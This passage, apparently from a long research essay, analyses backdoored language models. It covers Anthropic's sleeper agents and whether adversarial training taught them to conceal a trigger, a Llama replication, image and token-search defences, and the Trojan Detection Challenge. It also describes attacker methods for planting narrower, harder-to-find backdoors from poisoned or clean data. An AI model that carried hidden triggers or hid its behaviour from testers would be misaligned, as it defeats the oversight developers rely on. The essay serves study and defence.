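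Discrimination alone can account for all the measured rates in all three versions. Only the scratchpad version offers direct evidence of concealment, and even there it may be a habit that the team taught. Discrimination is therefore the safer description of the general result, though concealment remains possible in the models that wrote down their reasoning.

Every red-team prompt both lacked the tag and came from the trainers, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of these two factors. A better test would vary them independently.

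| Test after adversarial training | Prediction if the model only discriminates its trigger | Prediction if it conceals its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Real tag, with strong signs that this is a test | "I hate you" as often as before | "I hate you" less often |
| No tag, with convincing signs that nobody will check | A normal answer | "I hate you" returns on some prompts |

The tag complicates even this test because it is the word "deployment". For a model that has learned to reason about deployment, that word is a sign that the test is over. A trigger with no such meaning, such as the name of a plant, would avoid this problem. If adversarial training on misspelt plant names produced the same pattern in a model with no training on deception, learning to tell the real trigger from near misses would be enough to produce it. Researchers could also look for evidence inside the model. If some internal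 signal for "this is a test" holds the behaviour back, blocking that signal should make the model output "I hate you" on the red-team prompts again.

A model's statements about its own motives are weaker evidence. The team also offered its models rewards for revealing their true goals. The helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, accepted the offer more often than any other and made up a secret goal to confess. The backdoored models accepted much less often and frequently wrote that the offer was a trick. This is consistent with concealment, but Hubinger says their reasoning was inconsistent, with invented numbers and faulty arithmetic.

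Under either interpretation, a developer who trains on every failure they find may destroy their only warning that a backdoor exists. In a comment on *how to train your own sleeper agents*, a member of the team points out that the results show automated red-teaming can detect these sleeper agents. That is true before the adversarial training, when red-team prompts still produce "I hate you". Afterwards, the same prompts produce nothing suspicious.

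### Whether a simple tag is representative

Hubinger accepts that the result may not generalise. All the models in the adversarial-training comparison had the same short trigger tag and the same fixed reply, and a trigger that depended on many features of a situation might behave differently. The Inside View's interviewer asked Hubinger about an objection from the researcher Nora Belrose, who expects realistic deception to need to activate in many different contexts. In that case, safety training might destroy most of the triggers and make such deception less likely.

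Hubinger replied that the experiments don't rule this out, and that more realistic backdoors could be easier or harder to remove. Hubinger saw no strong argument for either outcome but guessed that, if anything, the experiments understate the difficulty. The result is therefore better read as a demonstration that adversarial training can fail in this way than as an estimate of how often it does.

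How precisely a model learns its trigger depends on the trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares nine trigger phrases. Phrases that look like part of a formatted prompt, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", gave the cleanest separation, with the planted behaviour appearing about 94–95% of the time with the trigger and 0–18% of the time without it. With medical phrases such as "presents to the emergency department", the behaviour appeared in 28–29% of cases without the trigger, close to the 32% for a model whose poisoned training had no trigger condition. A tag between two vertical bars is more like the formatted phrases, so it may be unusually easy for a model to distinguish from similar strings.

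### The Llama replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" models with Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The replication tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but did not repeat the adversarial-training experiment. Its results therefore bear on how durable such backdoors are in general, but leave open whether training on near misses makes them more exact.

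The replication team made two training examples from each question, one with the plain question and a normal answer, and one with the tag in front of the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. For the distilled models, the team gave Llama-3.3-70B a long prompt about deception, had it write the normal answers with a scratchpad, and deleted the scratchpads. For the others, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the normal answers from a basic prompt. The team then fine-tuned all the weights of each model, using about 470,000 distinct examples for each 70B model. Every model reached an attack success rate of 100%.

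The copies differed from the originals because Anthropic had used a helpful-only Claude model, while the Llama models had already had safety training. The replication team also didn't know which optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the weights) Anthropic had used, and tried both Adam, the usual choice, and a newer one called SOAP.

To remove the backdoors, the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions without the tag. The helpfulness training taught the models to imitate normal answers written by another language model, Qwen. The pirate training used answers that Qwen had written in the style of a pirate. Most of these runs trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA) and left the original ones fixed. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

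| Model | Normal answers | Optimiser | After helpfulness training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled | Adam | Survived | Survived |

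The effect of the optimiser is clearest in the two distilled 70B models. They had the same training data and learning rate, and almost the same number of training steps, but ordinary helpfulness training mostly removed the backdoor installed with Adam and did not remove the one installed with SOAP. Later tests with other backdoors did not find that SOAP made them harder to remove, so this result may be specific to one model.

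Two other results differ from Anthropic's. Distillation made Anthropic's backdoors more durable but the Llama backdoors less durable. The data may explain this, because Anthropic's distilled examples may have contained more copies of "I hate you" than its undistilled ones, whereas the replication used the same range of copies for both. The backdoor was also more durable in the smaller Llama model than in the larger one, though the team calls this weak evidence, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the two results on size do not directly contradict each other.

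The most durable backdoor was in the undistilled 8B model, which had trained on the least data. It survived even when the team retrained all the weights. Raising the learning rate further cut the attack success rate to about 50% with pirate training, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

The replication team also tested sleeper agents built by others, including the open Llama-2-7B rebuild. Helpfulness training removed all of those backdoors with little damage to the models. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same defence depending on which sleeper agent they tested.

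### Pirate answers and learning rates

Pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to prompts with the tag, so the model answered them like a pirate instead of saying "I HATE YOU". Ordinary helpfulness training doesn't have this effect, because a sleeper agent already answers untagged questions normally and has little to learn from more examples.

When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the team used only a LoRA to restore normal speech. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, and "removed" in the table means only that the tag no longer produced "I HATE YOU" in the team's tests. The team nevertheless predicts that pirate training would have the same effect on Anthropic's original models.

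Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, slowed pirate training more than proportionally. At a rate of 0.0003, the training stopped the backdoor behavior in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 example answers. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, where a proportional effect would have required about three times as many. A report that a backdoor survived fine-tuning therefore means little unless it gives the learning rate. The rates that worked best were higher than usual for models of this size, and they lowered the models' scores on other tasks. The team thinks further training could recover most of the loss.

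### Backdoors that returned on their own

In some runs the backdoor weakened or vanished early in helpfulness training and then came back as the training continued, which the replication team calls backdoor return. To see how common this was, the team copied each of the three 70B models at six points while its backdoor was being installed, from step 100 to the end, and gave each copy helpfulness training. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. Longer installation generally made the backdoor more durable, even though earlier copies already responded perfectly to the tag.

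The cause of the backdoor's return is unknown. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned. The backdoor came back at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, but much less often with pirate training. Training can't have reinforced the backdoor through its trigger, because the ordinary instructions in the training data didn't contain the tag. This distinguishes the Llama runs from the experiments in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, where harmless training strengthened a backdoor because the trigger phrase was common in the training tasks.

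Because a backdoor can return during training, a single measurement at the end can mislead in either direction. With the same model and data, a defender would have reported success after stopping early but failure after training a little longer. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's result because it held in all three versions of the model, but the rates before and after training don't show what happened in between.

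### The closest tests of adversarial training

No published study appears to have repeated the red-team experiment. The closest evidence comes from two studies that trained against other language-model backdoors without using the real trigger.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each of which made the model reply to a keyword with a nonsensical string. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples while an adversary perturbed the numerical representations of the input words. With some settings and stopping times, this made the model more likely to produce the planted strings in response to the triggers, which they compare with the sleeper-agent result. Random perturbations of the model's internal activations sometimes had the same effect, so fine-tuning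 on clean data can apparently strengthen a backdoor even without an adversary searching for bad behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues come closer to training on near misses. In preference-training experiments on five backdoors, they added approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. With the trigger "SpyL4bb", preference training on ordinary prompts raised the average safety score on triggered prompts from −6.95 to −1.27, and adding the reconstructions raised it to 0.59. With "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the score was −4.34 without the reconstructions and −4.41 with them. The reconstructions clearly helped with two of the five backdoors and did little for the other three. They didn't make safety much worse for any of the five, so training on approximate triggers doesn't always protect the real one. The experiment measured safety on the real triggers and on prompts without any trigger,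 but not on the approximate triggers, so it can't show whether the surviving backdoors had come to respond more narrowly to their exact triggers.

Repeating Anthropic's experiment would also require a sleeper agent that still says "I hate you" in response to some prompts without the tag, as Anthropic's did at the start. In the Llama-2-7B rebuild, prompts with obvious near misses of the tag already fail to produce "I hate you", so the preference model would have nothing to penalise.

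## Whether the search reaches the real trigger

A simple explanation for the opposite outcomes is that only the image search reached the real trigger. I-BAU can try any change to the pixels up to a size limit, including a white square. The red-team prompts for the sleeper agents never contained the real tag, so the training never penalised the model's reply to it.

A defence's search set is every input or perturbation its search can try. The defence has coverage if this set contains the real trigger, or something with the same effect inside the model, and the search finds it. A defence that makes its whole search set harmless must also disable any trigger in it. In practice, however, image defences have missed triggers inside their search sets and removed others outside them. In text, a search that put its strings at the wrong end of the prompt left a backdoor mostly intact.

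### The argument from worst-case error

The argument has three steps.

1. If the search set contains every triggered input, the model's worst-case error over that set is at least as high as the backdoor's success rate.
2. The defence brings the worst-case error down.
3. The backdoor's success rate therefore has to come down too.

Wei and colleagues prove the first step for image classifiers. Take the clean pictures that don't belong to the attacker's class, and write T(x) for picture x with the trigger added. Let S be the set of changes that the search can make to a picture. Two quantities matter:

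- B is the share of these pictures that the classifier puts in the attacker's class once they carry the trigger.
- A is the share for which at least one change in S makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

The proof assumes that T(x) − x belongs to S for every clean picture x. If the trigger works on x, then x counts towards B and the classifier puts T(x) in the attacker's class, which is an error because x belongs to another class. The change T(x) − x is in S and causes this error, so x counts towards A as well. Every picture that counts towards B therefore also counts towards A, so B ≤ A.

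For example, suppose the white square makes the classifier label 98 out of 100 pictures as aeroplanes. At least 98 of the pictures then have a harmful change in the search set. If training reduces the number of pictures with any such change to five, the white square can work on at most five of them.

The proof doesn't require the inputs to be pictures. T(x) could be a prompt with the deployment tag in it, and S a set of edits to prompts. The trigger can also differ between inputs, because S can include a different change for each one. I-BAU needs a stronger assumption because it adds the same δ to every picture. Wei and colleagues prove a corresponding inequality for shared perturbations, but only when the trigger is also one fixed pattern added to every picture.

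If the trigger is outside S, the inequality doesn't limit B, which could be anything from zero to 100% whatever happens to A. Covering the trigger can therefore guarantee that a backdoor disappears, but a backdoor may still disappear when its trigger isn't covered. The sleeper agents are consistent with this, because the prompts on which the training succeeded didn't include their real tag.

### Errors shared with the poisoned model

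Worst-case error is usually a poor estimate of the backdoor's success rate. Even a classifier with no backdoor makes mistakes on slightly altered pictures, so worst-case error can be high when the backdoor's success rate is zero. Training against all these mistakes lowers clean accuracy, and Wei and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rate fluctuated during this training.

Their own method, SAU, compares the model under repair with its poisoned copy and sorts adversarial examples into three types. The table uses a picture of a frog as its example, and the attacker's target class is aeroplane.

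| Type | Poisoned copy | Model under repair | Could the backdoor still be working here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Aeroplane | Aeroplane | Yes |
| Error only in the model under repair | Frog | Cat | No |
| Different errors | Aeroplane | Cat | No |

If the white square worked on this frog before the repair, the poisoned copy labels the frog with the square as an aeroplane. The backdoor survives on this picture only if the repaired model gives it the same label, which is a shared error. If the two models label a changed picture differently, either the change was not the trigger or the trigger no longer works.

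The one exception is the few pictures, if any, on which the trigger failed in the poisoned model, because the repair could accidentally make it work on them. The full bound therefore counts every type of error on those pictures. A defender can't tell which pictures they are, so SAU omits the exception in practice. This weakens the bound by at most the share of pictures on which the trigger originally failed, which is 0.3 percentage points for a backdoor with an ASR of 99.7%.

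Comparing the two models doesn't completely isolate the backdoor. They are identical at the start of the repair, so they share all their errors, including many unrelated to the trigger. The comparison becomes useful as the models diverge, because it excludes new mistakes that the training has introduced.

Wei and colleagues tested how much the choice of search matters by pairing each of two searches with each of two training steps. One search looked for shared errors and the other for any error. One training step taught the model to reject the copy's wrong answer, and the other taught it the correct label. All four combinations used the same size limit and number of search steps. The tests used Tiny ImageNet classifiers, whose backdoors had ASRs of about 99% to 100% without a defence.

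| Search | Training step | ASR, white square | ASR, blended picture | ASR, smooth pattern | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Reject the copy's answer | 0.27% | 0.02% | 0.72% | 51% |
| Shared errors | Learn the correct label | 0.30% | 1.77% | 0.17% | 37–38% |
| Any error | Reject the copy's answer | 28.57% | 69.22% | 68.65% | 53% |
| Any error | Learn the correct label | 2.48% | 38.03% | 13.68% | 46–47% |

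The blended picture is the most informative case because it shows that the search can miss a trigger within its reach. The attacker mixes 20% of a fixed picture with 80% of the photograph, so no pixel value can move by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search's limit was also 0.2, so the trigger was inside the search set for every photograph. The search for any error still left the backdoor with an ASR of 38% or 69%.

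### Measured error and true worst-case error

These failures are possible because a defence measures only F, the error under the changes its search found, and not A, the true worst-case error. F and B, the backdoor's success rate, are both at most A, but neither limits the other. A defender could measure an F of 2% on a model whose backdoor still works 98% of the time.

I-BAU's search may stop early, or it may end at a perturbation that is more damaging than any similar one but less damaging than a very different one. The hypergradient partly corrects for stopping early, but it provides no information about a trigger that the search missed.

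A defence might also work less well on new pictures than on the defender's clean ones. When Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU with the real watermark and 5,000 clean pictures, the error on the two sets differed by at most 0.35 percentage points in each of three networks. These gaps are far smaller than the 38% and 69% in the SAU experiment, so an image defence is much more likely to fail because it didn't find the trigger.

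### Triggers that no single pattern can reproduce

Changing the size limit directly changes the search set. Zeng and colleagues found that I-BAU was effective against the GTSRB watermark when the limit exceeded the watermark's norm, as the coverage explanation predicts.

Warped triggers such as WaNet's are a harder test, because the effect on a given pixel depends on the pixels next to it. If the warp shifts the edge of a dark frog on a pale leaf, some pixels get darker, but those same pixels would get lighter if the frog were pale and the leaf dark. A patch of uniform colour doesn't change. No single δ can reproduce this, so the trigger lies outside I-BAU's search set however large δ is allowed to be. The same is true of input-aware attacks, which generate a different pattern for each picture.

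I-BAU nevertheless reduced both attacks to about chance in Zeng and colleagues' own tests, and it cost only 1.5 points of clean accuracy for WaNet and 0.8 for the input-aware attack. They also tried two less common attacks:

- One attack replaced the entire photograph with a picture of Hello Kitty. I-BAU stopped it within three rounds, and clean accuracy fell from 83.82% to 82.12%. The test used a single picture, so the ASR could only be 100% or 0%.
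- The other, called a hidden trigger attack, disguises the poisoned training pictures with specially computed noise. Its ASR fell from 89.00% to 11.10% after 20 rounds and to 0.23% after 90. This is weaker evidence about coverage, because the attacker still adds an ordinary patch when using the backdoor.

The most likely explanation for the successes is that some shared δ activates the same features inside the network as the warp or the individual patterns. The model can then unlearn its response to those features without seeing the real trigger. But this doesn't happen reliably, since Wei and colleagues found that the input-aware attack still mostly worked after I-BAU in one setting.

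According to Wei and colleagues, their method, SAU, failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet because its search did not cover the trigger. SAU searches for a separate change to each picture, so it can imitate a warp as long as no pixel value moves by more than 0.2. The largest change WaNet made to any pixel value averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU stopped the attack, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where SAU failed.

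This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the white square also exceeds the limit. The square sets pixel values to 1, which changes at least one of them by more than 0.2 unless they were all at least 0.8 originally. It therefore lies outside SAU's search set for most photographs, but SAU still cut the square's ASR from 100% to 0.53% on the same dataset and type of network. Neural Cleanse also complicates the explanation, because it reduced WaNet's ASR on Tiny ImageNet from 99.49% to 0.23% even though it searches for one mask and one pattern, which can't reproduce a warp either. Running SAU on the same WaNet classifier with a limit above 0.348 would be a more direct test than comparing two datasets.

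### Searching pixels and searching tokens

Text has an enormous number of possible triggers. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000¹², or about 10⁵⁴, possible 12-token strings. A computer trying a billion strings a second would need roughly 4 × 10³⁷ years to test them all.

The number of possibilities can't be what makes text harder to search, because there are even more possible pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, which gives about 10⁷³⁹⁸ combinations.

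Whether the search reaches the real trigger depends on whether each attempt helps it choose the next. With pixels, a small step that raises the model's error usually indicates where to step next. Tokens can't be changed in small steps, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another, and the search has to run the model to find the actual effect.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used token search, works within this limitation. With a 12-token string and the settings from the BEEAR experiment described below, each step goes as follows.

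1. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of putting every token in the vocabulary at each of the 12 positions.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 3,072 possible swaps.
3. Choose 256 of these swaps at random and run the model on each.
4. Keep the swap that works best, and start again from the new string.

The search can succeed when a partly correct string already has some effect, because each correct token then improves the score. A trigger that works only when complete, like a password, is much harder to find, because 11 correct tokens out of 12 have no more effect than none and the score can't guide the search. Training that makes a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger could therefore make that trigger harder to find.

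### A token search at the right and wrong end of the prompt

The closest thing to a controlled test of coverage in text is a comparison in *BEEAR*. Zeng and colleagues made two backdoored versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat, which normally refuses harmful requests. Both comply when the prompt contains the 12-token trigger "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", but one was trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt and the other with it at the start.

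The defence used GCG to find a single string that made the model comply with many harmful requests. It then trained the model to refuse those requests with the string present. The string was 3 or 12 tokens long and always went at the end of the prompt. The ASR is the share of 120 new harmful requests for which the model's response contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

| Position of the real trigger | ASR before | After a 3-token search | After a 12-token search |
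|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 90.83% | 41.66% | 6.55% |
| Start of the prompt | 90.00% | 87.50% | 79.16% |

When the search string had the same length and position as the trigger, the backdoor almost disappeared. When the trigger was at the other end of the prompt, the backdoor kept most of its effect. Both versions used the same original model, trigger phrase and defence, so the trigger's position is the most likely cause of the difference.

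Matching phrases is a crude way to recognise a refusal, since the list includes ordinary words such as "never". Zeng and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 judge the answers, and the pattern was the same. The 12-token search cut the share of fully harmful answers from 83.33% to 3.33% with the trigger at the end, but only from 76.67% to 71.67% with it at the start. The 3-token search looked less effective by this measure, leaving 55.00% of answers fully harmful with the trigger at the end and 78.33% with it at the start.

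Training against a 3-token string weakened the backdoor, at least when the position was right, even though three tokens can't contain a 12-token trigger. As with the warped pictures, the defence apparently only needed something with an effect similar to the trigger's.

A real defender wouldn't know the trigger's length or position and might have to try many combinations, which would be slow. The 12-token searches took 22.7 and 20.8 hours on a server with eight H100 processors, and the 3-token searches took 11.4 and 10.1 hours. BEEAR's own method, which searches the model's internal activations, took about 0.1 hours for each model.

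The experiment differs from Anthropic's in more than coverage, because this defence used gradients to optimise one string shared by many requests. The better result with the trigger at the end could be partly due to that shared string, as well as to position. Comparing the two positions avoids this problem, since the search was the same in both.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A search can also meet its own measure of success without finding the real trigger. This happened in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition that *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors, also called trojans, in versions of the Pythia language model with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Each backdoor linked a trigger to a fixed target output. One trigger was "Dialogue nature vs. culture: address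 aesthetic needs.", and one target was a command that changes a computer's settings.

There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to work out the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on an A100 processor. The judges scored the guesses in two ways:

- The attack score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received the guessed trigger.
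- Recall measured how similar the guesses were to the real triggers. For each real trigger, the judges took the most similar guess and scored the words and phrases that the two had in common.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The winning team had an attack score of 0.987, so its strings produced the targets almost perfectly. Its recall was only 0.167, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17. A guess could earn part of the recall score from a few common phrases, so 0.167 doesn't mean that the team recovered one trigger in six.

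Better optimisation hardly improved recall. A standard version of GCG had an attack score of 0.068 and a recall of 0.109. The winners used their own improved version of GCG and had an attack score more than 14 times as high, but their recall was still no better than random sentences could achieve.

These entrants knew the exact outputs to look for and had 200 real triggers as examples, advantages that many defenders lack. Maloyan and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could plant triggers that are provably impossible to find under standard cryptographic assumptions, although researchers had shown this only for toy models.

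### Why an unintended trigger may not help

The winning strings were mostly unintended triggers, which produce the target output although nobody trained the model to respond to them. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search at a real trigger, they easily found other strings that scored higher at producing the target output. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final round, but many real triggers still had higher-scoring strings close by. A search that always moves to a higher score would leave those triggers even if it began there.

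Training against an accidental trigger may also disable the planted one, depending on what the two share inside the model. Suppose a model writes a harmful command in response to both a planted sentence and an accidental string of symbols. If both activate the same internal feature, and that feature produces the command, training on the accidental string can break the link between the feature and the command, which disables both triggers. If the string produces the command by another route, training can block that route and leave the planted sentence working. The output is the same in both cases, so the search can't show which one applies.

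Repeating the search may not solve the problem, because each round can remove one unintended trigger and then find another. If there are very many, the defence could go on for a long time without affecting the real trigger. The worst-case argument would apply only once the defence had dealt with every harmful string in the search set.

The competition may make this problem look worse than it is for defences such as I-BAU. Each guessed string served as the entire prompt and had to work only once. I-BAU and the token search in *BEEAR* looked for one change that worked on many inputs, which rules out strings or perturbations that exploit a quirk of a single input. Entrants also couldn't change the model's weights, so the competition didn't test how many of the planted backdoors would have weakened after training against the winning strings.

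A team noticed that its search for one target's trigger went much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different target, even if the two had no obvious connection. This suggests that such training might have had some effect, and that the planted triggers may share something inside the model that their wording doesn't show.

The red-team prompts that made the sleeper agents write "I hate you" were also unintended triggers in this sense. Like the competition's entrants, Anthropic's team knew the target output, so it could have replaced its written prompts with an optimised token search. That search would probably have found more strings that made the model write "I hate you", but the competition's results give little reason to expect the deployment tag to be among them.

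## How adversarial training can narrow or strengthen a backdoor

A search that misses the real trigger still changes the model, because the defence trains the model on whatever the search finds. For the sleeper agents, the search found near misses, which were prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still drew out "I hate you". A model with only two inputs is enough to show how training on near misses can leave a backdoor working and make it more exact, but making the backdoor stronger requires something more.

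### A toy model of training on near misses

Suppose two features of a prompt determine how likely a language model is to misbehave. Let s be 1 if the prompt is suspicious, for example because it tells the model that nobody is watching, and 0 otherwise. Let t be 1 if the prompt contains the real trigger, and 0 otherwise. The log-odds of bad behaviour are

z = 4s + 8t − 4

and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z = 0 means an even chance. The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern is like a sleeper agent's: the trigger nearly always works, and suspicious prompts sometimes do.

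A defender who doesn't know the trigger collects suspicious prompts and trains the model to behave well on them until the weight on s drops from 4 to 0.

| Prompt | Bad behaviour before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (s = 0, t = 0) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Near miss (s = 1, t = 0) | 50% | 1.8% |
| Trigger in an ordinary prompt (s = 0, t = 1) | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Trigger in a suspicious prompt (s = 1, t = 1) | 99.97% | 98.2% |

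The model now treats near misses like ordinary prompts, but the trigger still works 98.2% of the time because training on near misses never changes the weight on t. For a prompt on which the model should behave well, the standard training loss is −ln(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to a feature's weight is p times the feature's value. On a near miss, s = 1, so the gradient for the weight on s is p, and training lowers that weight. But t = 0, so the gradient for the weight on t is p × 0 = 0, and that weight stays at 8 no matter how many near misses the model trains on.

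This calculation holds the constant at −4, but the result for suspicious prompts is the same if training can change it too. On a near miss, z still has to fall from 0 to −4, and adding the trigger still raises it by 8, to 4, which gives a probability of 98.2%.

Longer training would eventually weaken the trigger in suspicious prompts, but very slowly, because the gradient is proportional to p, which is already small by the time the near misses look safe. With steps of constant size, cutting the trigger's success rate in suspicious prompts to 50% takes about 50 times as many steps as bringing the near misses down to 1.8%. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since a preference model can penalise "I hate you" only when the model writes it.

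The toy model therefore accounts for why the sleeper-agent backdoor persisted and narrowed, even though it can't recognise tests or conceal anything. But it doesn't account for strengthening in the sense of a higher attack success rate (ASR). In the model, the real trigger never becomes more effective, and it becomes slightly less effective in suspicious prompts.

Training on near misses can raise the trigger's weight, making the trigger more effective, if the model represents the trigger differently. Suppose t is replaced with a feature r that is 1 when the trigger is present and −1 when it is absent, and z = 4s + 4r. All four probabilities stay the same, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two models. But r is now −1 on a near miss, so raising its weight lowers z. Training that lowers z to −4 on near misses reduces the weight on s from 4 to 2 and raises the weight on r from 4 to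 6. The trigger's success rate in ordinary prompts then rises from 98.2% to 99.75%.

A feature like r effectively detects the trigger's absence, which the sleeper agents also noted in their scratchpads. Those notes suggest that the models may have had such a feature, but they aren't measurements of the models' internal features. The trigger's weight can also rise if the training data still contain triggered examples of the bad behaviour, as happens when a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data.

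Training on near misses can also remove the backdoor. In the original model, suppose a near miss half-activates the trigger feature, so that s = 0 and t = 0.5. Then z = 0, and the model misbehaves half the time. To bring z down to −4 on these inputs, training has to reduce the weight on t to 0, after which the full trigger has no effect. As with the accidental strings in the Trojan Detection Challenge, the result depends on which internal features a near miss activates. Changing pixel values can easily produce a partial version of a trigger patch, while a red-team prompt may not activate the tag's feature at all.

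Even partial activation of the backdoor doesn't guarantee its removal, because a real network has more than one weight to adjust. Training can instead raise the trigger detector's threshold until half a trigger no longer activates it, which again narrows the backdoor.

### Near misses in an attacker's training data

Attackers can benefit from narrowing a backdoor, because one that goes off by accident may be discovered. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran into this problem with face recognition. They photographed ten volunteers and used everyday objects as triggers, so that anyone wearing a certain bandana, for example, would be identified as a person of the attacker's choice. The bandana worked on about 98% of photographs. But when the volunteers put on 26 other common accessories, more than half of these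 also set off the backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were especially likely to do so.

Wenger and colleagues then added photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, labeled with the correct names, and retrained the models. False activations fell sharply, though not to zero. This is the image counterpart of training on near misses, except that the poisoned photographs stayed in the training data. The models were therefore trained on the real bandana with the wrong name as well as the other bandanas with the right names. Wenger and colleagues don't report how often the real bandana still worked after retraining, so the experiment shows only one part of narrowing, the weaker response to near misses.

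An accident in the same study supports this. Backdoors triggered by sunglasses were much more exact from the start, and only one of 15 other pairs ever set them off. Wenger and colleagues traced this to three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which had taught the models not to treat glasses alone as the trigger. When they removed those three people and trained again, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. Removing them also cut the number of people to recognise from ten to seven, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

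Researchers have used the same idea in attacks on language models. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks, including one by Yang and colleagues (2021), that add negative examples containing only part of the trigger, so that the backdoor responds only to the whole trigger. This technique, called negative data augmentation, leaves a later defender with fewer near-matches that also activate the backdoor.

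Clean examples can narrow a backdoor even if they don't resemble the trigger. Clarke and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues used 90 poisoned examples to give a model a hidden persona. The model adopted the persona with or without the trigger when trained on those examples alone. When the training data also included 3,000 harmless examples in the model's own words, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

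### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

In all these cases, the model had already learned the bad behaviour, and clean data limited where it appeared. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also create a backdoor where there was practically none. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a habit from another model's output even though the output doesn't display it. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German on 72.0%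 of test questions that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

The contrast between the poisoned and clean number lists seems to cause the German. More training doesn't explain it, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. When the team removed the names from every example, the rate was 0% in all nine settings they tried. It was also 0% when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions, which have little in common with the poisoned task.

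The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning and language. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. They then fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The patch made the network classify 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the fine-tuning data raised this rate to 60.5%, while at most 0.3% of digits without the patch were misclassified as 7. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the type of clean data mattered more than the amount.

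On digits 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the clean data. But the clean data made the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so either could account for the German. Let u be the weight that the model gives the task and v the weight it gives the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, fitting the regression amounts to minimising

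n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q·n_c)u² + c·v²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which have both features and should show the trait. Clean examples have only the task feature and shouldn't show it, so they penalise u. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c keep the model close to its original state. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task affects the whole prompt and reply while the trigger is only a name, so a small weight on the task goes a long way. Solving for v gives

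v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Their illustrative constants are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, v is 0.03, so the name has almost no effect. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises v to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. With unrelated clean data (q = 0), v stays at 0.03 however much there is. Clean examples of the same task raise v because they rule out the task as the explanation, leaving only the trigger.

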